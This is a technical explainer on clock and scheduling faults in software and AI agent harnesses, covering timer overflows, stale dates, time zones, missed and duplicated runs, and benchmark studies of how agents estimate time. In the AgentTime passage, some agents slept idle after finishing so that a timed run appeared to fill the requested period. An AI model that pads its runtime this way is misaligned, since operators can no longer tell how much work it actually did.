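The original bug would have stopped causing failures at midnight UTC on 1 March, when adding a year to the date gave a valid date again. By then, the engineers had caused further harm by rushing out a repair without the full test or the usual gradual installation.

### Adding a month

Leap days come once every four years, but the same mistake can occur at the end of any long month. One month after 31 January 2027 would be 31 February, which does not exist. Programmers have to choose how to handle this, and programming languages have different defaults. Python's basic date type raises an error if a program tries to create that date, while JavaScript's older `Date` type counts three days past the end of February and gives 3 March.

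An agent sends invoices on 31 January and calculates its next run in JavaScript by adding one to the month. It skips February and runs on 3 March, then on the 3rd of every month afterwards, because it calculates each date from the previous one. Cron avoids this drift, but a job set for the 31st doesn't run in the five months that have no 31st. An agent that needs to run at the end of the month should be scheduled for the last day of each month, or calculate every date from the original one.

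### An error that grew with time, Dhahran 1991

A long run can cause harm even if no counter runs out. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for more than 100 hours.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the Patriot system counted time in tenths of a second. The software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds, but binary digits cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count was 3,600,000, so the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives an error of 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 after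 100. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in a third of a second, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

The software predicted the missile's position from the time between two radar detections. Two clock readings taken moments apart are wrong by almost the same amount if they are converted the same way, so most of the error should have cancelled out when one was subtracted from the other. But programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software. Subtracting a reading converted one way from a reading converted the other way left the whole error in the result.

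The Patriot system's timing error at Dhahran grew the longer the system ran, and people could have measured it. Israeli data had already shown some loss of accuracy after eight hours. Hefley, a software engineer who quoted the auditors' report in an online discussion, pointed out that the Army had assumed nobody ran the system for longer than that. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system would have reset the error to zero.

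Deep Impact's clock was presumably as accurate on 10 August 2013 as it had ever been. A counter that is about to overflow still gives correct readings, so someone has to know its limit to anticipate the failure, because checking its accuracy won't help.

### Timers in JavaScript

Many agent harnesses are JavaScript programs that run on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. To do something later, a program calls `setTimeout` with a delay in milliseconds. According to Node.js' *Timers* and the documentation for Node.js version 26.7.0, any delay larger than 2,147,483,647 milliseconds is set to 1 millisecond.

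The limit is 24 days, 20 hours and 31 minutes. A 30-day timer needs 2,592,000,000 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit, so it fires after one millisecond. The program logs a warning but raises no error. If the job then sets the same timer for its next run, that timer also fires at once, and the job keeps repeating with almost no pause between runs. Runs of a monthly job are always at least 28 days apart, so a harness that waits for the next run with a single timer will always have this problem.

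Cursor, a programming tool, has a setting for how often it cleans up worktrees, the separate copies of a project's files in which agents can work. In *Cannot set cursor.worktreeCleanupIntervalHours greater than setTimeout's 32-bit limit*, a user who had set it to 720 hours (30 days) in March 2026 reported that the cleanup ran ten times within 200 milliseconds. A reply confirmed that the 32-bit limit was the cause and added that Cursor reduced the interval to a safe 596 hours, but only after the first burst of cleanups.

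The agent framework OpenClaw has had related trouble in several places, including its heartbeat, a timer that regularly wakes the agent to check whether it has anything to do. SynapseAI's *Heartbeat every interval >24.8 days triggers infinite TimeoutOverflowWarning loop*, a summary of a user's bug report, describes a heartbeat set beyond the limit, which someone might do to keep the agent quiet. The process used all of the processor, leaked about 500 megabytes of memory a minute and wrote 17 megabytes of warnings a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in about 16 hours.

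Another report concerns the login token that OpenClaw uses for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding service. The program set a timer to renew the token before it expired, with a delay of 359,994,964,786 milliseconds, or 11.4 years. According to Wu Long's *When setTimeout Overflows and Your Agent Melts*, the timer fired, the program calculated the same delay, and the loop ran about 400 times a second while the agent stopped responding. Wu Long blames a rule in the code that guesses whether an expiry time is in seconds or milliseconds, but the figures don't fit this explanation. Unix time was then about 1.77 trillion milliseconds, so the expiry time was about 2.13 trillion, an ordinary date in 2037. A token with a very long life would give that result without any confusion over units, and Wu Long's stricter version of the rule would read it the same way. Wu Long also proposes a cap on every delay,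 which would stop the loop.

Programmers can also exceed the limit while trying to avoid it. On 2 February 2026, OpenClaw (2026) changed how it handled a time limit of zero, which is supposed to let a run continue indefinitely. Since a timer cannot hold an infinite delay, the new code used 30 days instead. That is also too long, so if the value went straight into a Node.js timer, a run with no time limit would have ended almost as soon as it started. There is no report of this happening. By April, OpenClaw had capped all such values at 2,147,000,000 milliseconds, so "no limit" now means just under 25 days.

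A program can wait longer than that by setting a series of shorter timers and checking the date after each one.

```
const STEP = 60 * 60 * 1000;          // one hour

function runAt(target, job) {
  const left = target - Date.now();
  if (left <= 0) job();
  else setTimeout(() => runAt(target, job), Math.min(left, STEP));
}
```

A 30-day wait can be split into 720 one-hour waits. The program then also rechecks the wall clock every hour, so sleep delays the job by at most an hour after the laptop wakes. Each wait must start the next one, or the job will never run. OpenClaw's job scheduler works in 60-second steps, and in an early version a job that ran for more than a minute could stop the scheduler, because the timer fired while the job was still running and the code returned without setting another.

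### Dates, uptime and long waits

The failures in this section have different triggers, which determine when an operator should expect them.

| Fault | Trigger | Next occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a month to the 31st | Date | 31 January 2027 |
| Leap-year arithmetic | Date | 29 February and 31 December 2028 |
| 32-bit Unix time | Date | 19 January 2038, or earlier for stored future dates |
| GPS week number | Date | 21 November 2038, or earlier in some receivers |
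| Boeing 787 counter, before the new software | Uptime | 248 days after power-on |
| Patriot clock error | Uptime | Grows every hour until a restart |
| Node.js timer limit | Length of the delay | Whenever a program asks for more than 24.8 days |

Date-driven faults hit every copy of a program at once, regardless of where it runs or when it started. Major rollover dates are far apart, and most agents running now will have been replaced long before the one in 2038. Month-end errors happen much more often. An agent may also stop because its certificates or tokens expire on a date that somebody chose deliberately. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* describes how one expired certificate interrupted encrypted traffic to Azure's storage service worldwide.

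Uptime-driven faults depend on how long a process or machine has been running. Agents that run for months are more exposed to them than most software, which developers restart each time they install an update. Copies of an agent that started on different days reach the limit on different days, unless an operator restarts them all together. There seems to be no public report of an AI agent failing because an uptime counter overflowed. Rebuilding and restarting an agent every few weeks, as changes in time-zone rules already require, would keep it well short of the 248-day limit.

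The Node.js limit is the one that has been shown to affect agent software. A fixed 30-day interval fails the first time it is used, so a developer who tests it will see the problem. But a delay calculated from outside data, such as the expiry time of OpenClaw's token, can stay within the limit for months before a single unusual value exceeds it and starts the loop.

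## What a language-model agent knows about the time

The timer faults in agent harnesses come from ordinary code, as did the Claude Desktop failure of March 2026, which was a fault in the app, not the model. The language model inside an agent has a more basic problem because it has no clock. It reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence records order but not time, so two messages look the same to the model whether the user sent them ten seconds or ten days apart, unless the text includes times.

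A model can therefore learn the present time only from text that the harness supplies or from a tool that reads a clock. Without either, it has to guess from its training data, which ended months before anyone used the model. Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model has learned from its training text how long tasks take people, and that the harness can give it a timestamp. But it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it writes. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer, with no difference in the text.

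An agent can fail in three ways. It may not know the present time, may misjudge how long work takes, or may have the right time but not act on it.

### How the date reaches the model

Claude's web and mobile apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The date is part of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's API, the interface for other programs, does not include this text, so developers who use it have to supply the date themselves.

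Claude Code also gives the model the date only once, when a session starts, according to Kubiak in *Claude is blind to time. Here's the fix Anthropic didn't ship*. Users can add more with a hook, a command that the harness runs at a set point. McFarlin (2026), in *Keep Claude Code up to date on time and date*, published a hook that adds the local date, time, zone and UTC offset to every message the user sends.

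Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, gives its model the date and time in two ways. A code change of 26 February 2026, *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context*, puts the user's local date and time zone name into the model's context. The harness sends an update when the date changes. The second way is a reminder that gives the UTC time to the second. In *current time reminders impl for system clock (2/n)*, rka-oai (2026) explains that the harness adds the reminder just before a request to the model, and always adds a new one after summarising the conversation.

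The operator can turn on reminders of the time, which are off by default, and set how many model requests pass between them (Vaughan, 2026, *Giving Codex CLI a Clock*). The model can also call a clock tool at any point, and if the harness can't read the clock, the run stops with an error. *Time-Aware Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the reminders to version 0.142.0, released on 22 June, but *Giving Codex CLI a Clock*, published in August, describes them as available only in test versions.

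The timing of these updates matters for an agent that works alone. McFarlin's hook runs when a user sends a message, so if an agent works from 02:00 to 08:00 without hearing from anyone, its timestamp is six hours old by the end. The Codex reminders continue during such a run because they depend on requests to the model. However, as Vaughan points out, an agent that makes few requests may go for hours without a reminder. This would affect an agent waiting for a slow tool.

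Another design is to timestamp every message. The open-source agent openskynet can add the date, time and time zone to each incoming message, along with the time elapsed since the previous one, such as "+30s". With the elapsed time included, the model doesn't have to subtract one timestamp from another.

### Today's date in the wrong zone

Even a current date can be wrong in the user's time zone. At 22:00 on 13 August in Los Angeles, it is 05:00 on 14 August in UTC. If the harness supplies only the UTC time and the user asks for something "tomorrow morning", the model may choose 15 August instead of 14 August.

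Vaughan suggests telling the model which zone to use, or having the program connected to Codex supply a time already adjusted to local time. The adjusted time would cause a new error, because the program sends Unix time and Codex labels the result as UTC. At 05:00 UTC, the reminder would read "22:00 UTC", and any reminder the agent then set in UTC would be seven hours off. Supplying the true UTC time with the local time and offset is better.

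An outside service can also add its own date. A developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* (2026), that attaching the company's web search tool changed the date the model gave. The developer ran the test at about 22:40 on Thursday 13 August in Bogotá, which is five hours behind UTC, and put the correct local date in the instructions. Without the tool, the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated that date. With the tool attached, it answered Friday 14 August, even though it never ran a search.

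Attaching the tool added about 4,400 tokens of text from OpenAI's platform, which included the UTC date. The model gave that text priority over the developer's instructions. The developer tried seven changes, including a note that the local date was authoritative, and none worked. In the developer's product, the model had already written the next day's date into plan titles and reminder confirmations while users' devices had the right date.

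In New York, an agent that mistakes the UTC date for the local date would be a day ahead if it ran after 19:00 in winter or 20:00 in summer. A 07:00 briefing would be safe, because New York and UTC have the same date at that hour. East of Greenwich, the error occurs in the morning and gives the previous day's date.

### How a supplied date goes stale

Suppose a user opens a session on Monday 9 November 2026, and the harness writes "Today's date: 9 November 2026" once, at the start of the context. On Tuesday the user returns to the same session and asks the agent to book a call for tomorrow. The model works from the date in its context and gets 10 November, which is that same day. If the user returns on Friday instead, "tomorrow" is 14 November, but the model still gets 10 November, three days in the past.

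If an agent schedules a reminder for a time that has already passed, the result depends on the scheduler. Pan, in *Your Scheduled Agent Has Four Clocks*, notes that the scheduler may run the job at once or raise an error without notifying anyone, so the user could receive the reminder immediately or not at all.

Summaries can also mislead a model about the date. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces older messages with a summary. If the summary drops the date, the model can only infer it from its training data and any dates in files. If the summary keeps a sentence such as "the client will reply tomorrow" without a date, the sentence is wrong from the next day on. An agent's saved notes can fail in the same way, so they should give the actual date instead of "today" or "tomorrow".

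Leaving an old date in place can save money, which is one reason harnesses do it. Model providers usually charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it matches the opening of the previous prompt, because they can reuse earlier computation. Changing the date at the top would lose that discount for everything after it. Adding the new time at the end of the conversation, as Codex does with its reminders, gives the model the current time and keeps the discount.

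For a scheduled run, the harness needs to give the agent both the current time and the time the run was scheduled for. Pan describes a job that starts at 23:59:30 to post the day's summary. The first call to the model fails, and the retry begins at 00:00:15. If the agent reads the clock then, it gets the correct date but may write about the wrong day.

### Misjudging how long work takes

An agent may need to estimate durations to decide whether it can finish a report before a meeting, or whether one run will overlap with the next. Garikaparthi tested such estimates in April 2026 with 68 tasks, including coding, debugging, summarising and answering questions. Each of four models estimated how many seconds a task would take and then did it. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both tended to predict tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that took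 a few seconds. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had smaller typical errors, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with the real times.

Models were also poor at choosing the longer of two tasks when the one that seemed harder was quicker. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of 11 such pairs. Before doing six longer jobs with tools, agents gave time estimates that were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that jobs that had run for ten minutes had taken 30 seconds.

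*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested much newer models under conditions closer to real use. It ran Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, each in its normal harness, on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. All three agents could check a clock. In the main experiment, agents were prompted to work on a task for a full stated period, from just over a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times, with a different period each time.

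The researchers also asked the agent to forecast how long each task would take, and compared the forecast with the time taken in a separate run that had no time limit. For 23 finished tasks, they asked the agent how long it had taken. The table gives typical errors as factors. For example, an error factor of 2.9 on a request to work for one hour means stopping after about 21 minutes or almost three hours.

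| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following a requested time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Typical error in forecasting | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Typical error in looking back, after researchers removed all times from the record | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

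Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to work. It usually ran over when asked to work for a short time and stopped early when asked to work for a long time. Most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained when Fable ran in Codex and Astra ran in Claude Code, so it came mainly from the models.

Access to a clock did not prevent these errors, partly because a model has to check it in time. On two hard questions with a 75-second limit, Fable reasoned first and counted the time only from its first clock check. In one case it had already reasoned for ten minutes by then, and it answered after 15 minutes. The harness therefore has to enforce any limit that matters, using a timer outside the model.

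Agents that ended on time had not always worked the whole time. Of 158 Astra runs with classifiable records, 14 explicitly slept after they appeared to have finished. An operator who sees that a two-hour job took two hours therefore can't tell how much work the agent did.

Astra was by far the best at keeping to a requested time, but its forecasts of how long tasks would take were slightly worse than Fable's. All three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, while the median tasks took them 13, 10 and 6 minutes. For a job that runs every day, an operator will get a better forecast from the logged durations of earlier runs than from the model.

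Estimates of elapsed time were much more accurate when the record contained times. With the full record, Sol's typical error was 7%, and a tool that reported the elapsed time made the estimates almost exact. The large errors in the table appeared only after the researchers had removed timestamps and other clues. Summarizing a long session can also remove these clues, so the harness should record the start time separately and keep supplying it to the model.

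### Failing to act on a time that is given

An agent that has the correct time may still use it badly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents look something up again when their information is old. A share price needs checking again after a few minutes, but a published regulation probably doesn't.

The researchers built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios. Each ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where people clearly preferred one option.

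One study scored 18 models by averaging two rates: how often the model called a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always called a tool would score 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, even when people thought it unnecessary. Stating the time between messages outright helped little.

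The models that reasoned before answering rarely mentioned the time. Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4% of the open Qwen3 models' reasoning texts. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but made little difference to most of the others. Extra training on part of the data produced large gains in the open models that received it, which had at most 8 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

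In negotiations, much depends on how a model is told about its deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job offer, including salary, bonus and start date. Each message used up time at a speaking pace of 150 words a minute, and both copies knew this. Some pairs were told only the total time at the start, while others also saw the seconds remaining at every turn.

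With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, 12 of 300 pairs (4%) reached a deal when they knew only the total time, and 97 of 300 (32%) did with the countdown. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, 98% to 100% of pairs reached a deal, so the model could negotiate within a short exchange. Its timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, more than the five in which it nearly always succeeded under a turn limit.

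A countdown helped, but two-thirds of the pairs still did not reach a deal. A short note at each turn that the deadline was approaching, with no number, worked better. This suggests that the model often had the information but did not act on it.

The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of ten model configurations. In follow-up tests in May 2026, the researchers told models to estimate the remaining time before each move. With this instruction, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 36% of deals, against 24% with the countdown. The same instruction did not help GPT-5 mini, which closed 14%, against 35% with the countdown. A harness that gives its agent a deadline should probably state both the time left and what to do about it, such as "ten minutes left; send the report now". Operators would need to test the wording on the model they use.

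*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler decisions with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The prompt described a situation, such as a stored result that expires after an hour, and the model chose among four actions, such as reusing or refreshing the result. Without special training, the model chose correctly in 37% of cases, whether or not the prompt included the elapsed time. After training on examples that included it, the model chose correctly in 99% of cases.

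The researchers also trained a version that received the elapsed time as a number fed directly into its internal calculations, which scored 93%. When they gave it the wrong number, its score fell to 33%. When the wrong number pointed to a different available action, the model chose that action about 90% of the time. It had learned to use the time without checking it. Plain code that compared the elapsed time with the limit was right every time, and the researchers recommend code for simple expiry checks.

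Scheduled actions also require the agent to make sure that something happens later. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) includes tasks in a simulated home, where an agent might have to run a device for a set period, check the room again later or cancel a scheduled action that has become unsafe. Of the 15 tasks with timing criteria, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 met all the timing criteria on 10, and Codex with Astra or Sol did so on 8. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the agents, but even the highest-scoring one missed at least one timing criterion on a third of the tasks.

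The failures often had causes other than a mistake about the date. Claude Code and Codex frequently submitted a schedule, but the device was not in the required state at the next checkpoint, or the room had not reached its target by the deadline. Agents using another harness, Hermes, sometimes never set up the later steps. An agent that books an action for 18:00 should therefore check after 18:00 that it took effect.

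### Which weaknesses a clock repairs

| Weakness | What a fresh timestamp or clock tool does |
|---|---|
| Not knowing the present time | Repairs it, if the date is current and in the user's zone |
| Misjudging how long finished work took | Repairs it almost completely, if the start time is available |
| Misjudging how long future work will take | Little: the agents in *AgentTime* had clocks and still missed by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 |
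| Not keeping to a requested duration | Depends on the model: Astra did well and Fable did not |
| Not acting on a time that is given | Helps some models; training, explicit instructions or code can do more |

Every scheduled agent should have access to the current time, since supplying it takes little effort and prevents the most obvious errors. The harness can enforce simple rules in code without the model, such as refusing to send an invoice twice in one month or refreshing a price after ten minutes. The model is needed when the right response depends on content, such as deciding whether a week-old email still deserves a reply.

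### Time-zone rules learned in training

A model also learns time-zone rules from its training text, and governments changed several of these rules in 2026. Most text about Vancouver gives its old winter offset, −08:00, instead of the new one, −07:00.

Suppose a user asks an agent on 10 November 2026 what time it is in Vancouver, and the harness supplies 17:00 UTC. The correct answer is 10:00, but a model that converts from memory with the old rule gives 09:00. If the user then asks for a call at 09:00 Vancouver time the next day, the model schedules it for 17:00 UTC instead of 16:00, an hour late.

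Unlike the clinic appointment booked in February, this is a new error made after the law has changed. It can happen even if the computer has the latest tz release, because installing a package doesn't change what a model learned in training. The old rule remains until the operator switches to a model that has learned the new one, and even that model may have read far more text with the old rule than with the new.

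Many models in use probably did not learn about recent clock-rule changes in training. According to Pan, the training data of models available in mid-2026 ended at various points in the previous 12 to 18 months, and British Columbia announced its decision on 2 March. Almost no current model can have learned in training about Cuba's change, which the government announced in October with eight days' notice.

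This error can result from how a harness supplies the time. Codex gives the zone name in one place and, with reminders on, the UTC time in another. To state the local time, the model has to supply the offset itself, possibly from memory. McFarlin's hook includes the offset, which the operating system calculates from its own rules, so the model only has to read it. For future dates, when the offset may differ, the model should pass the local time and zone name to a tool for conversion.

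None of the six experiments described above tested time-zone conversion from memory, so this risk is an inference from how models learn. Agents that can run code may avoid the error by using a date library when they treat the conversion as a calculation. The greater danger is probably a conversion made in passing, such as "that's 9 a.m. your time" in an email. An operator can check a model by turning its tools off and asking it for the Vancouver conversion that Winslett suggests as a test for databases.

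### Whether a model would notice a wrong date

A model may make a scheduled system safer because it can question a date that fixed code would accept. If the clock jumps 55 days ahead, a simple script sends next month's invoices immediately. A model that reads a daily job's notes and sees that the last entry is eight weeks old could stop and ask someone.

An agent might notice that the date it has been given is wrong, but public reports give little support for relying on this. In 2026 Cursor repeatedly supplied its agent with the wrong year. One user reported, in *Incorrect year in agent system context (user_info)* (2026), that the harness gave the date as "Sunday Jun 14, 2025" when the year was 2026. The weekday did not match the date, since 14 June 2025 was a Saturday, but the agent still answered 2025 when the user asked for the date.

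Users had reported the fault since February, beginning with *Date provided in user_info shows 2025 (in 2026)* (2026). In *Today is the Wrong Year* (2026), the agent put 2025 in a licence file although the computer's clock was right. In *User_info shows wrong year (2025 instead of 2026)* (2026), the wrong year affected database migrations, which are files that change a database's structure step by step. Tools usually run these files in order of the timestamps in their names, so one dated a year early could run before the changes it depends on. Cursor replied in *Incorrect year in agent context (user_info shows 2025 instead of 2026)* (2026) that an earlier fix had not fully worked and advised users to state the year in their prompts.

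Models sometimes object to a date, but in the reported cases the date was right. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) describes a case from April 2025 in which Google's model called dates in 2025 far in the future and blamed the clock on the user's machine. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user of Google's AI Studio reported that the model treated 2026 dates in a log as a bug. In *Cursor Slack Background Agent thinks its 2024* (2025), an agent without a date in its context hesitated to make a correct change to the year in a licence file.

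These reports are a biased sample, because people post on forums when something goes wrong. If a model caught a faulty clock and asked its user about it, the user would probably not file a bug report. Several of the reports also concern models from 2025. Still, they are consistent with the *ChronoState* result, in which the trained model followed a wrong time in about nine cases out of ten.

Fixed code can do some of this checking more reliably than a model can. A few lines that compute the weekday from the date would have rejected "Sunday Jun 14, 2025". Code can also refuse to start a run if the clock has moved further since the last run than the schedule allows. A model's objection is still worth reporting to a person or testing by comparing the clock with an independent time server. The model should not replace the date with its own estimate, because it may come from training data that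 is a year or more old.

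## Defaults for runs that are missed, repeated or late

Clock faults mostly cause a scheduled run to miss its start time or to start twice. The software needs a rule for both cases in advance, because they tend to happen at night or when a laptop wakes, with nobody watching.

### The options after a missed start

Suppose a job runs every hour and the machine is off from 07:50 to 13:50, so the job misses the six runs from 08:00 to 13:00. The scheduler can skip all six and wait for 14:00, run the job once to make up for them, or run it six times. *Enum CronTriggerMisfireInstruction*, a reference page for the .NET version of the Quartz scheduling library, defines a setting for each of these and warns that the last one starts the missed runs in rapid succession. If only one run is overdue, the scheduler can either run it late or skip it.

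If an hourly job misses six runs, making up all six makes sense when each run handles its own data, such as an import of one hour's sales. One run is enough when the job handles whatever is waiting, such as messages in an inbox. An agent that made up all six inbox checks would pay for six model runs and might send six similar messages. A person can also decide how many to make up, which is slow but sometimes best for an agent.

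### What common schedulers do by default

The table includes Temporal, a workflow engine that runs multi-step jobs and resumes them after a failure. It is unrelated to JavaScript's Temporal date interface.

| Scheduler | Missed start | Previous run still going |
|---|---|---|
| anacron | Runs once if the job is overdue | Does not start a second copy |
| systemd calendar timer | Runs once after sleep, skips after a shutdown | Leaves the current run alone |
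| Kubernetes CronJob | Runs late, with no deadline | Starts another run alongside |
| Quartz cron trigger | Runs once immediately | Starts another run alongside |
| Temporal | Runs late, up to a year | Skips the new run |
| Claude Desktop | Runs once for the latest time missed in seven days | Skips the new run |

Anacron is for computers that are often switched off. According to its manual page, *anacron(8)*, it checks whether each job has run in the last *n* days and runs the job if not. It records the date of the last run without the hour, so a daily job that ran at 23:50 can be due again twenty minutes later.

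systemd treats sleep and shutdown differently. A calendar timer catches up when a laptop wakes, but *systemd.timer(5)* gives the `Persistent=` setting, which does the same after a shutdown, a default of "false". A user who closes the lid at night therefore gets the 03:00 job in the morning, and a user who shuts down does not.

Kubernetes lets operators set a starting deadline, which is the longest a run can be delayed and still start. Its documentation gives the example of a twice-daily backup that may start up to eight hours late, because after that it is better to wait for the next one. Without a deadline, resuming a suspended CronJob immediately starts the jobs it missed, so an operator who suspends an agent during an incident could start old jobs by resuming it.

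Temporal's *Schedule* describes a catch-up window, which limits how late a missed run can start. The default is one year and the minimum is ten seconds. A year suits a job that must happen eventually, but it would let a reminder for Friday's meeting go out on Monday after a weekend outage. By default, Temporal also skips a run if the previous one is still open. A paused run counts as open, so one agent paused for investigation can block every later run.

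Agent products make a single catch-up run after missing scheduled runs. Anthropic warns that a 9 a.m. task in Claude Desktop may run at 11 p.m. if the computer slept all day, and suggests adding a rule to the prompt, such as one to skip a review after 5 p.m. A deadline in the scheduler would be more dependable, since models don't always act on the time. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes almost the same policy for its desktop agent, which runs the latest missed task and discards older ones.

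### A safety limit that stopped jobs

Kubernetes also limits how many missed runs it will count. A comment in its source code (Kubernetes, 2016) explains why. If the controller, the program that starts the jobs, fails on a Friday evening and someone restarts it on Tuesday morning, an hourly job has missed more than 80 runs, which should still be able to start. But a clock that is wrong by decades could produce so many missed runs that listing them would use up the controller's processor time and memory. For a job that runs every minute, a twelve-year error produces about 6.3 million missed runs. The programmers "somewhat arbitrarily" chose 100 as the limit.

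Without a starting deadline, the controller counts missed runs from the last scheduled run. In the documentation's example, a job is scheduled to run every minute from 08:30, but the controller is down from 08:29 to 10:21. The job has missed more than 100 runs, so it does not start. With a starting deadline of 200 seconds, the controller counts only the last 200 seconds, finds three missed runs and starts the job at 10:22. A short deadline makes this job more likely to recover.

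Without a deadline, the number of missed runs keeps growing while the job is blocked. Platform9's *Kubernetes CronJobs Failed with Error "too many missed start time (> 100)"*, a support note from a managed Kubernetes provider, quotes a log with 93,148 copies of the warning in ten days, about one every ten seconds. Stopping a cluster overnight could have the same effect. Kubernetes' *KEP-19* lists this fault among those a new controller should fix, and the new controller did so, according to Platform9's *IP Reconciler CronJob Fails to Run Due to 100 Failed Attempts*. The current Kubernetes documentation still describes the limit but adds that the CronJob will not stop running altogether. Operators should test this on their own version or set a deadline.

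A limit on catch-up work is still a good idea, since a large backlog may mean the clock is wrong. When an agent reaches the limit, it should alert someone and let the next regular run go ahead once the time is confirmed.

### At most once or at least once

A scheduler can crash between starting a job and recording the start, so neither order of these two steps guarantees exactly one run. If the scheduler records the start first, a crash before the job starts loses the run, so the job runs at most once. If it starts the job first, a crash before the start is recorded makes it start the job again later, so the job runs at least once.

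The choice of default depends on whether a missed run or a repeated one is easier to repair. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* describes the cron service that most of Google's internal teams use. The service generally skips a run rather than risk doing it twice, because a job's owner can notice a missed run and start it by hand, but cannot recall a newsletter that has already been sent. Davidovič also points out that no single rule fits every job, since a clean-up that runs every five minutes can miss a run but a monthly payroll cannot.

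By contrast, a Kubernetes CronJob with no deadline and the default setting for overlapping runs will run at least once, and the Kubernetes documentation recommends writing jobs that are safe to repeat.

### Naming a run

A system can recognise a repeated run if both attempts carry the same name. Google's cron identifies each launch by the job's name and its scheduled start time. Several copies of the service share a record of launches, and the lead copy starts a job only after a majority of them have recorded its launch.

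Including the scheduled time in a job's name matters when the scheduler copy in charge crashes just after a launch. In Davidovič's example, a short job finishes before another copy takes over. The new copy can see from the scheduled time that this run is complete. Otherwise it can't tell the finished job from an earlier run, so it launches the job again. Kubernetes also builds job names from the CronJob's name and the scheduled time, and Temporal adds the time to each run's identifier.

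An idempotency key applies this idea to outside services. The agent sends a label with its request, and if the service receives the same label again, it returns the first result instead of acting twice. For a job called `pay-supplier` due at 08:00 UTC on 7 December, the key could be `pay-supplier/2026-12-07T08:00Z`.

An idempotency key should identify the piece of work, such as the day for a daily report or the invoice for a payment. If New York's repeated hour makes a daily 01:30 job start twice, keys built from the two UTC times would differ, so the service would accept both runs. A key built from the local date, such as `daily-report/2026-11-01`, would stop the second run. A job that runs every 20 minutes should keep running through the repeated hour, so its keys need UTC times.

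### Why a second agent run is harder to recognise

A script that runs twice usually sends the same request twice, so a service can compare the two requests. But an agent may write "Your refund is on its way" in the first run and "We have refunded your order" in the second. It may also choose a different action, such as issuing a refund the first time and a voucher the second.

This affects keys that depend on the content of a request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time bucket, such as one hour. Changing one word of an email would change the key. With one-hour buckets, the key would also change if the first attempt came at 13:59:58 and the second at 14:00:03.

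*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) calculates keys from selected input fields, which avoids the wording problem if the fields are well chosen (customer and order numbers, for example). By default, its tools recognise a repeated key for only 24 hours. If an operator restores Tuesday's copy of an agent on Friday and the agent repeats Wednesday's work, the tool no longer recognises the key. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns against retrying just because a key has expired.

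Agents also create duplicates within a single run. When a request times out, it may have failed, succeeded without the reply getting through, or still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this in 25,930 runs with six simulated services, including mail, billing and software deployment. The instructions were to do everything exactly once. The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs where a request had succeeded and the reply was lost, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs.

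Suppose a request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it. If the agent checks after 30 seconds, finds nothing and sends another, both take effect. Waiting longer prevents this only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Li proved that checking alone cannot solve the problem. An agent that always retries a lost request within some time *T* will also retry a request that is merely slower than *T*, because the agent has the same information in both cases.

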